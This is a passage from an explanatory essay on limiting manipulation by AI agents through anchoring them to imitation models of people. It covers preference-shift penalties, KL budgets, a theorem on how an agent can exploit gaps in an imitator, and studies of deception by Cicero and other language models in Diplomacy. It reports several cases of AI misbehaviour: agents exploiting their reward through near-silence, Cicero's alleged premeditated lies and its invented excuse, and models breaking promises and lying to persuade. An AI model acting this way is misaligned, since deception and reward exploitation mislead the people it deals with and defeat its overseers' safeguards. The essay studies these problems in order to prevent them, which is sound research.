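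To limit an agent's effect on people, designers would have to estimate people's beliefs and preferences and compare them with some acceptable course of change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tried this for systems that choose what to show people online. A recommender trained for long-term engagement can do better by shifting its users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. The researchers trained a network to predict users' choices from their past behavior and to infer the preferences behind those choices. They could then simulate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before deployment.

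The paper uses two reference points instead of trying to define good and bad changes in taste. The first is the user's initial tastes, and the second is the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which the paper calls "natural" preference shifts. The penalized recommender earns reward for choices that would also have pleased the user with either set of tastes. The scores below are from simulated users.

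| Recommender | Engagement with current tastes | By initial tastes | By "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without the penalty had the most engaged users, but what they chose had no value to them when judged by their original tastes. Adding the penalty made their choices valuable by that standard and reduced engagement by 30%.

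The penalty worked almost as well when training used the learned model of users instead of their true behavior. However, that model overrated the unpenalized recommender, estimating the sum of its three scores at 8.9 when the true figure was 6.3. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but an error in this direction is worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model to enforce a fixed limit.

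The results show little more than that the method can work in principle. The penalized recommender trained on the same three scores, so their sum should be expected to improve. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and they had to assume how preferences lead to choices. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, such as coming to love a new kind of music.

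Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove an agent's incentive to change people instead of penalizing the change. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, and they give political beliefs as an example. The agent's reward is calculated as if the delicate part had developed under a default policy, so the agent gains no reward by changing it.

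In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects a reward of 10. Under the new objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

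Farquhar and colleagues prefer a trusted policy as the default, and an anchor policy could fill that role. The negotiator's score would then depend on what the buyer would have believed after talking to an ordinary person, so a bluff that changed the buyer's mind would earn no more than the ordinary conversation would have. This addresses manipulation more directly than any limit on the negotiator's words, provided that someone can estimate what the buyer would have believed.

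An agent can still change users' preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. In a simulation of content recommendation, the new objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting is also radicalizing, and an agent could show it purely because it is interesting.

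Agents whose job is to change minds pose another difficulty. A tutor whose score ignores everything the pupil learns has no incentive to teach. Designers would have to make the score depend on changes in belief that come from good explanations but not on those that come from tricks. That requires a definition of manipulation, which the quantilizer's guarantee did not require.

### Measuring the effect

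The most direct approach is an experiment. Suppose 5% of customers who deal with human sellers come away with a false belief about the product. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 7% with the agent, a company would need to randomly assign about 2,200 customers to the agent and another 2,200 to human sellers, then ask them all what they believe. A large company could do this in a day. It could also tell customers what the seller had left out and ask whether they would still make the same decision. This would help it detect cases like the one-sided investment adviser, whose clients believe nothing false.

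But an agent that matches the human figure still misleads 5% of its customers, and they may not be the kind of people human sellers mislead. Human sellers might mislead customers more or less at random, while the agent misleads only those with large savings and poor memories. The losses would then be much greater even though the overall rate was the same. A company would notice only if it had recorded those characteristics and compared the groups.

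The effect on a person also doesn't show how the agent produced it. One customer might buy a smoke alarm after reading the test results, and another because the seller made her feel like a bad mother. Both own a smoke alarm and correctly believe that it works, but only the second was manipulated, and someone would have to read the conversation to find that out.

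## Whether the anchor is real people or a model of them

A cap or a divergence budget protects people from actions that people rarely take. But designers can only calculate how far an agent is from an imitation model, not from people themselves, and every such model is wrong somewhere. If the model assigns a 1% probability to a deception that no person would attempt in that situation, the agent's allowance starts from 1% instead of zero.

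### Close to the model, far from people

Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two coins. Suppose the coin that represents people never lands heads, and the coin that represents the model lands heads 1% of the time. By the usual measure, the model is an excellent imitation, with a divergence D(people‖model) of only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes lands heads and they never do. An agent with a budget of 1 nat of divergence from the model could land heads 36% of the time.

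Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. KL divergence does not, so an agent can be close to an imitation model, and the model close to real people, while the agent's divergence from people is infinite. The directions in which the two divergences are measured add to the problem. An imitation model learns from records of what people did, so training penalizes it heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but only slightly for giving some probability to things they never do. An agent can exploit this second kind of error.

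The ratio cap does follow a rule of this kind. If the agent takes an act at most 10 times as often as the model, and the model takes it at most 5 times as often as people, then the agent takes it at most 50 times as often as people. But imitation training doesn't limit the ratio between the model's rate and people's. With the two coins that ratio is infinite, and a 0.01-quantilizer anchored to the model could land heads every time.

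Errors in rare situations barely affect the model's training loss. Suppose the model makes the 1% error only with recently bereaved clients, who account for one conversation in 100,000. The error adds about a ten-millionth of a nat to the model's average loss per conversation. Designers would never notice an increase that small, but an agent that earns more by deceiving bereaved clients has an incentive to find the error.

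An imitator's own mistakes also lead it into unusual situations, where its errors can compound. As Cohen and colleagues recount in their work on imitation, Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that an imitator with an error rate of ε in the situations people get into can have an error rate as high as T²ε in the situations it gets into itself over T steps. At 0.1% per message, the error rate over 20 messages could be as high as 40%.

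### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

Better imitation might seem to be the answer. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem says that even an ideal imitator would leave an opening.

Their imitator starts with every computer program that could predict a person's behavior. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then raises or lowers the weights according to how well the programs predict. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, would need unlimited computing power.

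Now take an event E that has never happened in the records, such as the first inquiry about a newly invented kind of investment fund. The proof goes as follows:

1. For any program that predicts people, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens. From then on, the twin predicts that the person will do whatever earns the agent's highest score.
2. The twin needs extra instructions for recognizing E, calculating the score, searching for a good plan and deciding when to stop searching. If these take Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
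3. Until E happens, the program and its twin make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has such a twin. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict score-maximizing behavior.
5. The imitator must then give any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the score-maximizer gives it. The maximizer's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

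The records may show that investment advisers never lie to clients, but they can't show what advisers would say about a kind of fund that didn't exist when the records were made. A careful imitator therefore has to allow a small chance that advisers would say whatever sells the fund, and the agent can then do so regularly.

The limit in the last step covers everything the agent does after E, however long it runs. If the extra instructions take 1,000 bits, the switch uses at most 693 nats. An agent allowed 0.05 nats per message accumulates that much in about 14,000 messages, and it can save its allowance by imitating people until E happens.

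The theorem guarantees only that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget. A perfect optimizer would find one that scores at least as well, but a real training run might not. Whether such a policy is harmful depends on what the score rewards. Cohen and colleagues assume that the designers' score is faulty enough for near-maximal scores to be dangerous.

A tight ratio cap still helps. Suppose Δ is 30 and the imitator gives the switch the minimum probability, about one in a billion. A cap of 100 then lets the agent switch about once in ten million tries, while a KL budget of 1 nat lets it switch about 6% of the time. But a cap of 2^Δ would allow the switch every time, even if no person would behave that way.

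How much this matters for real models depends partly on whether they resemble Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues cite the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) criticizes the larger claims for the method, including that it justifies preferring simple explanations and that it is an ideal for machine learning to aim at. That criticism bears on how heavily the switch is penalized, which the theorem measures in program length. But the switch would still be possible, because any imitator that represents its uncertainty accurately must leave some probability for conduct that its data cannot exclude.

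### Why more data helps so little

The theorem's bound does not depend directly on the amount of human data. More records help only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe and the switch incurs a larger penalty.

This happens very slowly. An agent that can see the date meets an unprecedented event every morning, because each date is new, but 15 bits are enough to pick out any one day from the next 90 years. Doubling that period adds a single bit, or 0.69 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove the more extreme result that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because some later event can always be described by a round number. After a million conversations, for example, the ten-millionth is still to come and is just as easy to describe.

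The formal result is weaker in practice than it sounds because the next very simple event might be a million years away. Cohen and colleagues' comparison with self-driving cars is better evidence, since the cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The same is probably true of conversation, because new products, news and slang appear all the time. Designers can retrain the imitation model often or restrict the agent to a narrow job, but something new could still come up.

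### A teacher that stopped talking

Language models are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues used their teaching agents to test whether a real imitation model leaves a similar opening. Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the agents' anchor. A second model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores.

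The researchers first tried the usual penalty, a fixed amount per nat. Once the agent found a strategy that scored well enough, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so kept the agent from learning anything. They then built the agent so that it could not exceed a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

Switching to near-silence raised the agents' scores for two reasons. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and short exchanges fit more student replies into a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments). With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not force the student into silence, but it used nearly all of its 10 nats trying. One of the four 10-nat agents learned much less than the others, and the researchers discarded it.

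Under a budget of 10 nats, the agent can do something in every conversation only if the anchor does it in at least one in e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher this silent while a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from people. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not count such conversations. Text from the web includes broken transcripts with blank turns, so silent teachers may be more common there than in classrooms. In that case, Mixtral imitated its data correctly, but the data were a poor record of how teachers behave.

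The researchers also retrained the agents on longer conversations of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a low average divergence per token does little to prevent them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

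| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues say that these results do not directly confirm the theorem, because both Mixtral and the training were too weak. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple behavior while departing little from the anchor model. It does not test whether maximizing the score is simple, because silence was simple for an unrelated reason and the agent never had to search for a clever plan.

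The silence was also not manipulation, and there was no person in the conversation to manipulate. Some manipulative habits are about as simple as silence, such as calling every student brilliant or inventing a deadline in every message, and an agent could plausibly adopt one with a similar departure from the anchor. Lies tailored to each listener count as simple in the theorem because "find the plan that scores best" is a short instruction, but the experiment doesn't show whether an imitation model treats that instruction as simple.

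Testing would probably catch a silent teacher, since anyone who reads a few transcripts can see the problem. It would be much less useful against an agent that behaves like a person until something unprecedented happens, because the tests would have to include that event.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to anchor the agent to the cautious imitator from their earlier work, which acts on its leading models' lowest estimates and otherwise asks a person. Suppose it has three models of how a negotiator would open in an unfamiliar situation:

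| Opening | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the true price | 85% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Bluff | 15% | 10% | 12% | 12.3% | 10% |
| Forge a rival offer | 0% | 0% | 8% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Ask a person | – | – | – | – | 10% |

With a budget of 1 nat, an agent anchored to the average could forge an offer in 46% of negotiations, but one anchored to the cautious imitator could never do so, because two of the three models assign forgery zero probability.

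This restores the guarantee if the true model of people is among the leading models, because the lowest probability then can't be higher than the true one. Replacing the human probability in the KL formula with a smaller number can only increase the divergence, so an agent within b nats of the cautious imitator is also within b nats of people, for any budget b. The same inequality restores the quantilizer's cap, since a probability at most 100 times the imitator's is also at most 100 times the human one.

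Cohen and colleagues sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do." Sometimes the leading models differ so much that no policy stays within the budget. The agent must then be able to decline to act, and ideally a person takes over.

### How often it would have to ask

The guarantee requires the true model to stay among the leading models. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the total weight of the models ranked at or above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays among them forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For 99% confidence, α has to be at most a hundredth of w, but designers can only guess w.

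A small α makes the imitator safer, but it has to ask for help more often. When the first inquiry about the new fund arrives, each program's prediction differs from that of its twin in the theorem, so the imitator asks an adviser, whose answer counts against the twins that were wrong. Other twins diverge at other events. Even after the imitator has learned to predict people well, it must still consider any twin whose extra instructions are shorter than about log₂(1/α) bits. If the true model takes 1,000 bits to describe, that includes twins with 1,000 bits of extra instructions, which is enough to specify any one of an astronomical number of events.

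Cohen and colleagues' proof that requests become rare also gives a bound. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most:

(number of actions) · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

This bound is far too loose to plan with. It is about 10⁵⁰ for the simulated travel agent, while the imitator made about 487 queries. The low count is encouraging for the method, but the simulation was tiny.

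*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the imitator, drew a long debate about this. A critic described a case with N candidate models, all but one of them bad, where each bad model behaves well until it goes wrong on a different decision. The imitator can't tell the models apart in advance, so it has to ask about all N decisions. If the true model's initial weight is one in N, and N is astronomically large, the method is useless.

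Cohen agreed that the number of requests could grow this fast but thought it unrealistic, because early observations should eliminate a large share of the wrong models at once, as a single paragraph of real text would. After that, the number of requests depends on the weight of the treacherous models relative to the true one. Cohen expected this ratio to be manageable, because a treacherous model has to predict people correctly and also determine when to stop doing so. The critic replied that the shortest program that predicts well may be treacherous. If the true model needed even 100 more bits than a treacherous one, the ratio would be 2¹⁰⁰.

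Neither side proved its case about the ratio, but the critic's example does show that the theorem alone doesn't make the method practical. Another participant sketched an algorithm for a simplified setting, and the number of requests it makes depends mainly on the same ratio. The disagreement is therefore mainly about a quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

The proof's other requirement is that the true model be on the list. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many contexts, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They suggest that if the closest model on the list rarely does something bad, the imitator will rarely do it either, but they haven't proved this. Their results about how events unfold also require the world to respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. This condition fails if customers react differently to a message once they learn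 that a machine wrote it.

### Attempts to make it practical

Nobody can run the cautious imitator as Cohen and colleagues define it, because it compares every candidate model. They suggest approximating it with a small group of trained models, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. Networks trained on the same records in the same way may well share their mistakes, and taking the minimum across the models doesn't remove an error they all make.

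Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) give the closest practical method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, though it has a different origin. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws a response from a model picked at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that response, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it declines to answer. They prove that the chance of a harmful response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. When s and R are both 1, the algorithm is exactly the minimum rule applied to whole responses.

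This theorem requires only enough models that rarely do harm. No model has to be exactly right, unlike in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Like the quantilizer's guarantee, this theorem holds without a definition of harm.

In one test, two sources drew ordinary images, and a third hid a credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It gave no answer 37% of the time when R was 1, and always gave one when R was 4. But this was an easy case, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so agreed completely, and the third gave its own images a probability of one.

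Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may overlap very little, even if all of them are harmless. The problem gets worse as replies get longer. If an imitator's models overlap by 99% at each word, it completes a 200-word reply without asking for help only 13% of the time. At 95%, it does so about once in 28,000 replies. Overlap is much easier to get for yes-or-no answers, so the method suits an agent that approves refunds better than one that negotiates them. The guarantee also covers only single responses, not harms that arise over several interactions, as a lot of manipulation does.

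*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it declines less often. In one version, when every candidate has failed, the system has a 50% chance of returning one of the rejected candidates with the most support. This makes the system more useful, but the probabilities in an agent's anchor would no longer be guaranteed to stay at or below the human ones.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, the agent can do almost as well as the mentor while its rate of asking falls toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that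 also seek reward. These agents mostly follow an ordinary learning algorithm and ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

These results are more hopeful than the critic's example, but the 2024 result assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. That is doubtful for manipulation, because a remark that one client ignores may frighten another into selling a house, even if the two look alike in every record.

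Even a perfect cautious imitator would avoid only what people never do. Cohen and colleagues claim no more than this, and they expect the restriction to allow only "decently-superhuman" performance. The imitator can still deceive in the ways people do, because all the leading models correctly predict that deception. Asking for help doesn't prevent this, because the person who answers may also decide to lie.

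## What the Diplomacy agents show

Diplomacy is a good test of anchoring because its players negotiate at length and many of them lie. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders simultaneously. Units of equal strength block each other, so an attack usually needs support from another player. Promises of support aren't binding, and an ally who trusts one may leave a border undefended.

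### How Cicero worked

Meta's agent Cicero played this full version of the game in English in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero as combining a planner that chooses moves with a language model that writes messages to fit them.

The planner starts from an imitation model that takes in both the board and the conversations. It uses piKL to predict the other players' moves, then picks Cicero's own orders in response. Next it picks a move to suggest to the player Cicero is talking to. That move must be at least a tenth as likely as the player's most likely move, according to both the search and a model of what people discuss. Among these moves, the planner picks the one that helps Cicero most.

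Cicero's language model was trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. It drafts a message to match the planned orders, and a series of filters removes bad drafts. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in live games they rejected 53% of drafts. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders look less likely. A third estimates how each draft would change the recipient's next move. If eight drafts differ enough in their value to Cicero, this filter drops the worst three and picks at random from the rest.

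This third filter amounts to a mild quantilizer. It can make a message at most 1.6 times (8/5) as likely as it was among the drafts that reached the filter.

### What was anchored and what was not

| Part of Cicero | Tie to human behavior |
|---|---|
| Predictions of other players' moves | piKL, with λ between 0.001 and 0.3 in most positions |
| Cicero's own moves | A penalty for moves people rarely make, with λ at 0.003 |
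| Wording of messages | Imitation of human messages, given the planned orders, followed by filters |
| Number of messages | Imitation, plus rules that made Cicero talk more |

Cicero had no KL penalty or divergence budget on its messages. For its own moves, it maximized its expected score minus λ · ln(1/τ(a)), the penalty for improbable acts that Carey criticized.

The penalty gives Cicero some reason to keep its word, because the imitation model bases its predictions partly on the conversation, and people usually do what they have just promised. But the reason is weak. Suppose Cicero has promised to stay out of the English Channel, and people who promise this keep their word 95% of the time and attack through the Channel 1% of the time. The penalty for attacking is then 0.003 × ln 95, or about 0.014, more than the penalty for keeping the promise. Cicero will attack whenever that raises its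 expected share of the final score by more than 1.4 percentage points. If people attacked only once in 10,000 times, the threshold would double to about 2.7 points.

Messages needed a different safeguard because the human messages included lies. Bakhtin and colleagues labeled every training message with the orders it seemed to imply. If they had used the orders players actually gave, the model would have learned to promise support while planning an attack.

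A separate model produced the labels. Its training data excluded the 5% of turns most likely to involve a lie. A turn was suspicious if a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would have been likely at the start of the next turn. The labeling model treated each message as sincere, so it labeled a false promise of support as "support." The lies stayed in the training text for the language model, but the language model learned to make a promise when the plan was to keep it.

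Experts judged 93% of the resulting unfiltered messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a model trained without these labels. Much of Cicero's honesty therefore came from deliberately departing from human behavior. People who are about to attack a neighbor rarely say so, and the researchers found that hostile plans sometimes gave the language model combinations of inputs it had seldom seen in training.

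### Did anyone notice?

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

The site told users that it took part in AI research, but the players did not know that an AI was in their game. Bakhtin and colleagues withheld this partly because players in an earlier experiment had tried to find the bot so they could attack it. Nothing in the messages from the 40 games suggested that anyone thought Cicero was an AI. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but the other players did not pursue it.

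This shows that an agent can negotiate with people for hours and seem human. It is weaker evidence that an agent would seem human to someone actively looking for a machine. The short turns also helped Cicero pass as human, because people in a hurry make similar mistakes.

### Diplodocus and the strength of the anchor

Diplodocus, a related agent, played a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one opponent was a machine but not which. An average player would score about 14%.

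| Agent | Anchor during training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | λ of 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | λ of 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | None for itself, but its opponents imitated people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks use Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength. Three expert players, who did not know which agent was which, each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with.

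The results provide little evidence about whether an agent must play like a person to do well among people. BRBot was not restricted to humanlike play in training, and its score is within the margin of error of the Diplodocus scores.

Even Diplodocus was only loosely anchored when it played. After the first turn, both versions chose their own moves with λ at 0.0001. At that setting, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score multiplies a move's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. So neither Diplodocus nor Cicero shows what a tight limit on moves would do.

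### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *AI Deception*, a survey of deceptive AI systems, citing examples from Cicero's games.

In the clearest example from Park and colleagues, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea at England's expense. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. The researchers call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it reassured England.

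The order of events rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that Cicero made England a sincere promise and Germany later offered something better. But Cicero recalculated its orders every time it sent or received a message, rather than holding one plan from start to finish. In the league games, a separate machine handled the conversation with each player, and only messages from that player interrupted it. Cicero's messages to England could therefore lag behind what it had just agreed with Germany.

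The planner also set orders only for the current turn. A model that imitates people supplied the orders for later turns, so an offer to help if someone invades may not have been based on a calculated plan.

The message to England was a lie if the orders Cicero had calculated when it sent the message included the attack. If they did not, Cicero made a promise that fitted its plan and dropped it after recalculating. The conversation alone does not show which happened.

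In general, Cicero's betrayals were probably dropped promises rather than planned deception. The language model wrote messages to match the current plan, the plan changed often, and breaking a promise carried little penalty. Cicero also did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over a whole game, so it could not plan to win a player's trust and exploit it several turns later.

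Some of Cicero's messages contradicted its plan. In five games that an early version played against people, reviewers found 20 such messages among 1,013. The filter for contradictions caught 65% of these and also removed 24% of the other messages. At those rates, about 1% of the messages Cicero sent would have conflicted with its plan, or roughly 50 in the league. Most were probably mistakes. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero found that none of the contradictory messages the filter blocked would have helped it.

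*AI Deception* also describes a lie unrelated to strategy. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. That is an ordinary thing for a person to write. The designers knew that the language model invented details of a personal life and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such inventions, but this one got through.

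Cicero withheld information more deliberately than it lied. Its value filter removed messages that would lead the recipient to act against Cicero's interests, including those that gave away an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to not announcing that you are about to play rock in rock-paper-scissors. The same filter would tend to remove a warning to an ally that an earlier promise no longer held. Cicero could therefore make a sincere promise, abandon it and leave the ally still relying on it. "Largely honest" fairly describes how well Cicero's statements matched its plans when it made them, but not how much it told its allies.

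### Two dozen games with labeled lies

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* measured Cicero's behavior in 24 new games, with more than 200 player-hours of human play. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. The players knew they would face bots. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also entered their planned orders before each round of talks, which showed when someone had changed their mind.

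Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had played no better than the humans. It gained far more territory than they did with some countries, such as Austria, where Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers and human players with 1.0. With Italy, which takes more careful coordination, the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

The researchers used software to translate messages into orders. They counted a broken commitment when a player promised an order but did not give it, and a successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggested order that was not in the original plan.

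| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Person to a person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Per message, Cicero broke its word to people half as often as people broke theirs to each other, and it was half as persuasive as they were. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* concludes that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered deception or persuasion.

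The comparison looks different when made per player. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat, and people sent about 107. Counting all recipients, that comes to 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

These counts are also rough. Only about half of the commitments that the software flagged as broken were actually broken, and it missed nearly 30% of the real cases. It couldn't detect a betrayed alliance if nobody had named a specific move. It also counted unannounced changes of plan, so it couldn't distinguish a lie from a promise the player later dropped. If Cicero stated its moves more explicitly than people did, the software would have caught a larger share of its broken promises than of theirs.

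The players were poor judges of honesty. People labeled 45 of their own messages to each other as lies, and the recipients caught five. Recipients marked 7.1% of all messages from other people as lies, and marking that share at random would have caught about three. Players were more suspicious of Cicero, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies. They also lied to it more, in 5.3% of their messages to it compared with 2.0% of those to people. Some of Cicero's weakness at persuasion may therefore reflect distrust of machines, which its opponents in the league had no reason to feel.

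The players' ability to spot the bots is also less impressive than their scores suggest. The study used an F-score, which combines the share of bots a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But bots held about two-thirds of the opposing seats, so if the score measures how well players identified bots rather than humans, a player who accused everyone would have scored nearly 0.8.

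The evidence that tactics mattered more than talk is stronger. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message added 0.2 supply centers, an effect indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Meta's own simulations, however, show some benefit from conversation. A copy that neither sent messages nor took account of them averaged 10.5% against six ordinary copies, compared with the 14.3% an equal player would get. Being the only player left out of the talks is probably a bigger disadvantage than being one of four.

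A 2025 follow-up, *Should I Trust You?*, looks for deceptive proposals before the victim acts on them. It translates each proposal into orders and uses estimates of the game's value to calculate what each side would gain, since an offer too good to be true may be a trap. This method flagged human lies with high precision, whereas a language model asked to judge the messages flagged many honest ones. The researchers also planned to apply the method to Meta's collection of 13 million messages, which has no thorough deception labels. People can check the messages the method flags there, but that won't reveal how many lies it misses.

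### Language models without the anchor

General-purpose language models can now play the full game without training on human Diplomacy records. They learned from human text, but their moves and messages are not constrained to resemble those of human Diplomacy players. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four such models over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises, Kimi K2 broke 51%, and the other two fell in between.

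These figures cannot be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise. They also include promises broken by mistake. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep the promises that require the least sacrifice. But support orders are also hard to write correctly, so a model can break a promise of support without meaning to. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the benchmarked models' orders. An AI judge counted the broken promises, and repeated judgments agreed on 84% of a sample.

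In a separate experiment, models had to win over six hostile opponents using an assigned method. Lies and apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The opponents were all copies of one small model, so the result shows little about people. But an agent rewarded for changing minds in this experiment would have had a reason to lie.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) measured whether models' messages agreed with their stated objectives. Across 1,864 messages, every model it tested scored above 0.98. A player can score this high and still break promises, so the result is compatible with the high rates of broken promises. The test does not compare messages with the orders that follow.

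Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that language models and people use different negotiation tactics, and that training the models on human messages narrows the gap. The study covered eight tactics, including reasoning, compliments and reassurance. In human games, players who used more of any of them tended to gain more territory, though active players also wrote more.

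None of the eight tactics is deception, and a sincere reassurance counts the same as a false one. A model could match people on all eight and still lie more often. The models in these three studies also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may negotiate differently.

### Rarer, commoner or better timed?

Cicero broke promises less often than people did per message, and about as often per player. The best explanation for the low rate is that it based its messages on the moves it planned, which is a separate safeguard from anchoring. The anchor that kept its moves close to human play was too weak to prevent a profitable betrayal.

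Nobody has shown whether Cicero timed its betrayals better than human players do. Its planner broke a promise only when it predicted a gain, while people also betray out of anger or panic, so there is reason to expect Cicero's betrayals to gain more on the board. But the planner didn't account for the effect on Cicero's relationships, which could make the betrayals less beneficial over a whole game. Cicero's high scores don't show that its timing was better, since good tactics would produce high scores anyway.

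None of these studies varied the anchor while counting lies. Researchers lack a record of each promise alongside the orders Cicero had calculated when it made the promise, which they need to separate lies from promises it later dropped. For each betrayal, they would also need to know how much the victim lost and how often, by the imitation model's estimate, people would have done the same in that position. Repeating the games at several values of λ would then show whether a tighter anchor makes betrayals rarer or only removes the least profitable ones.

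## What language models trained against a reference model show

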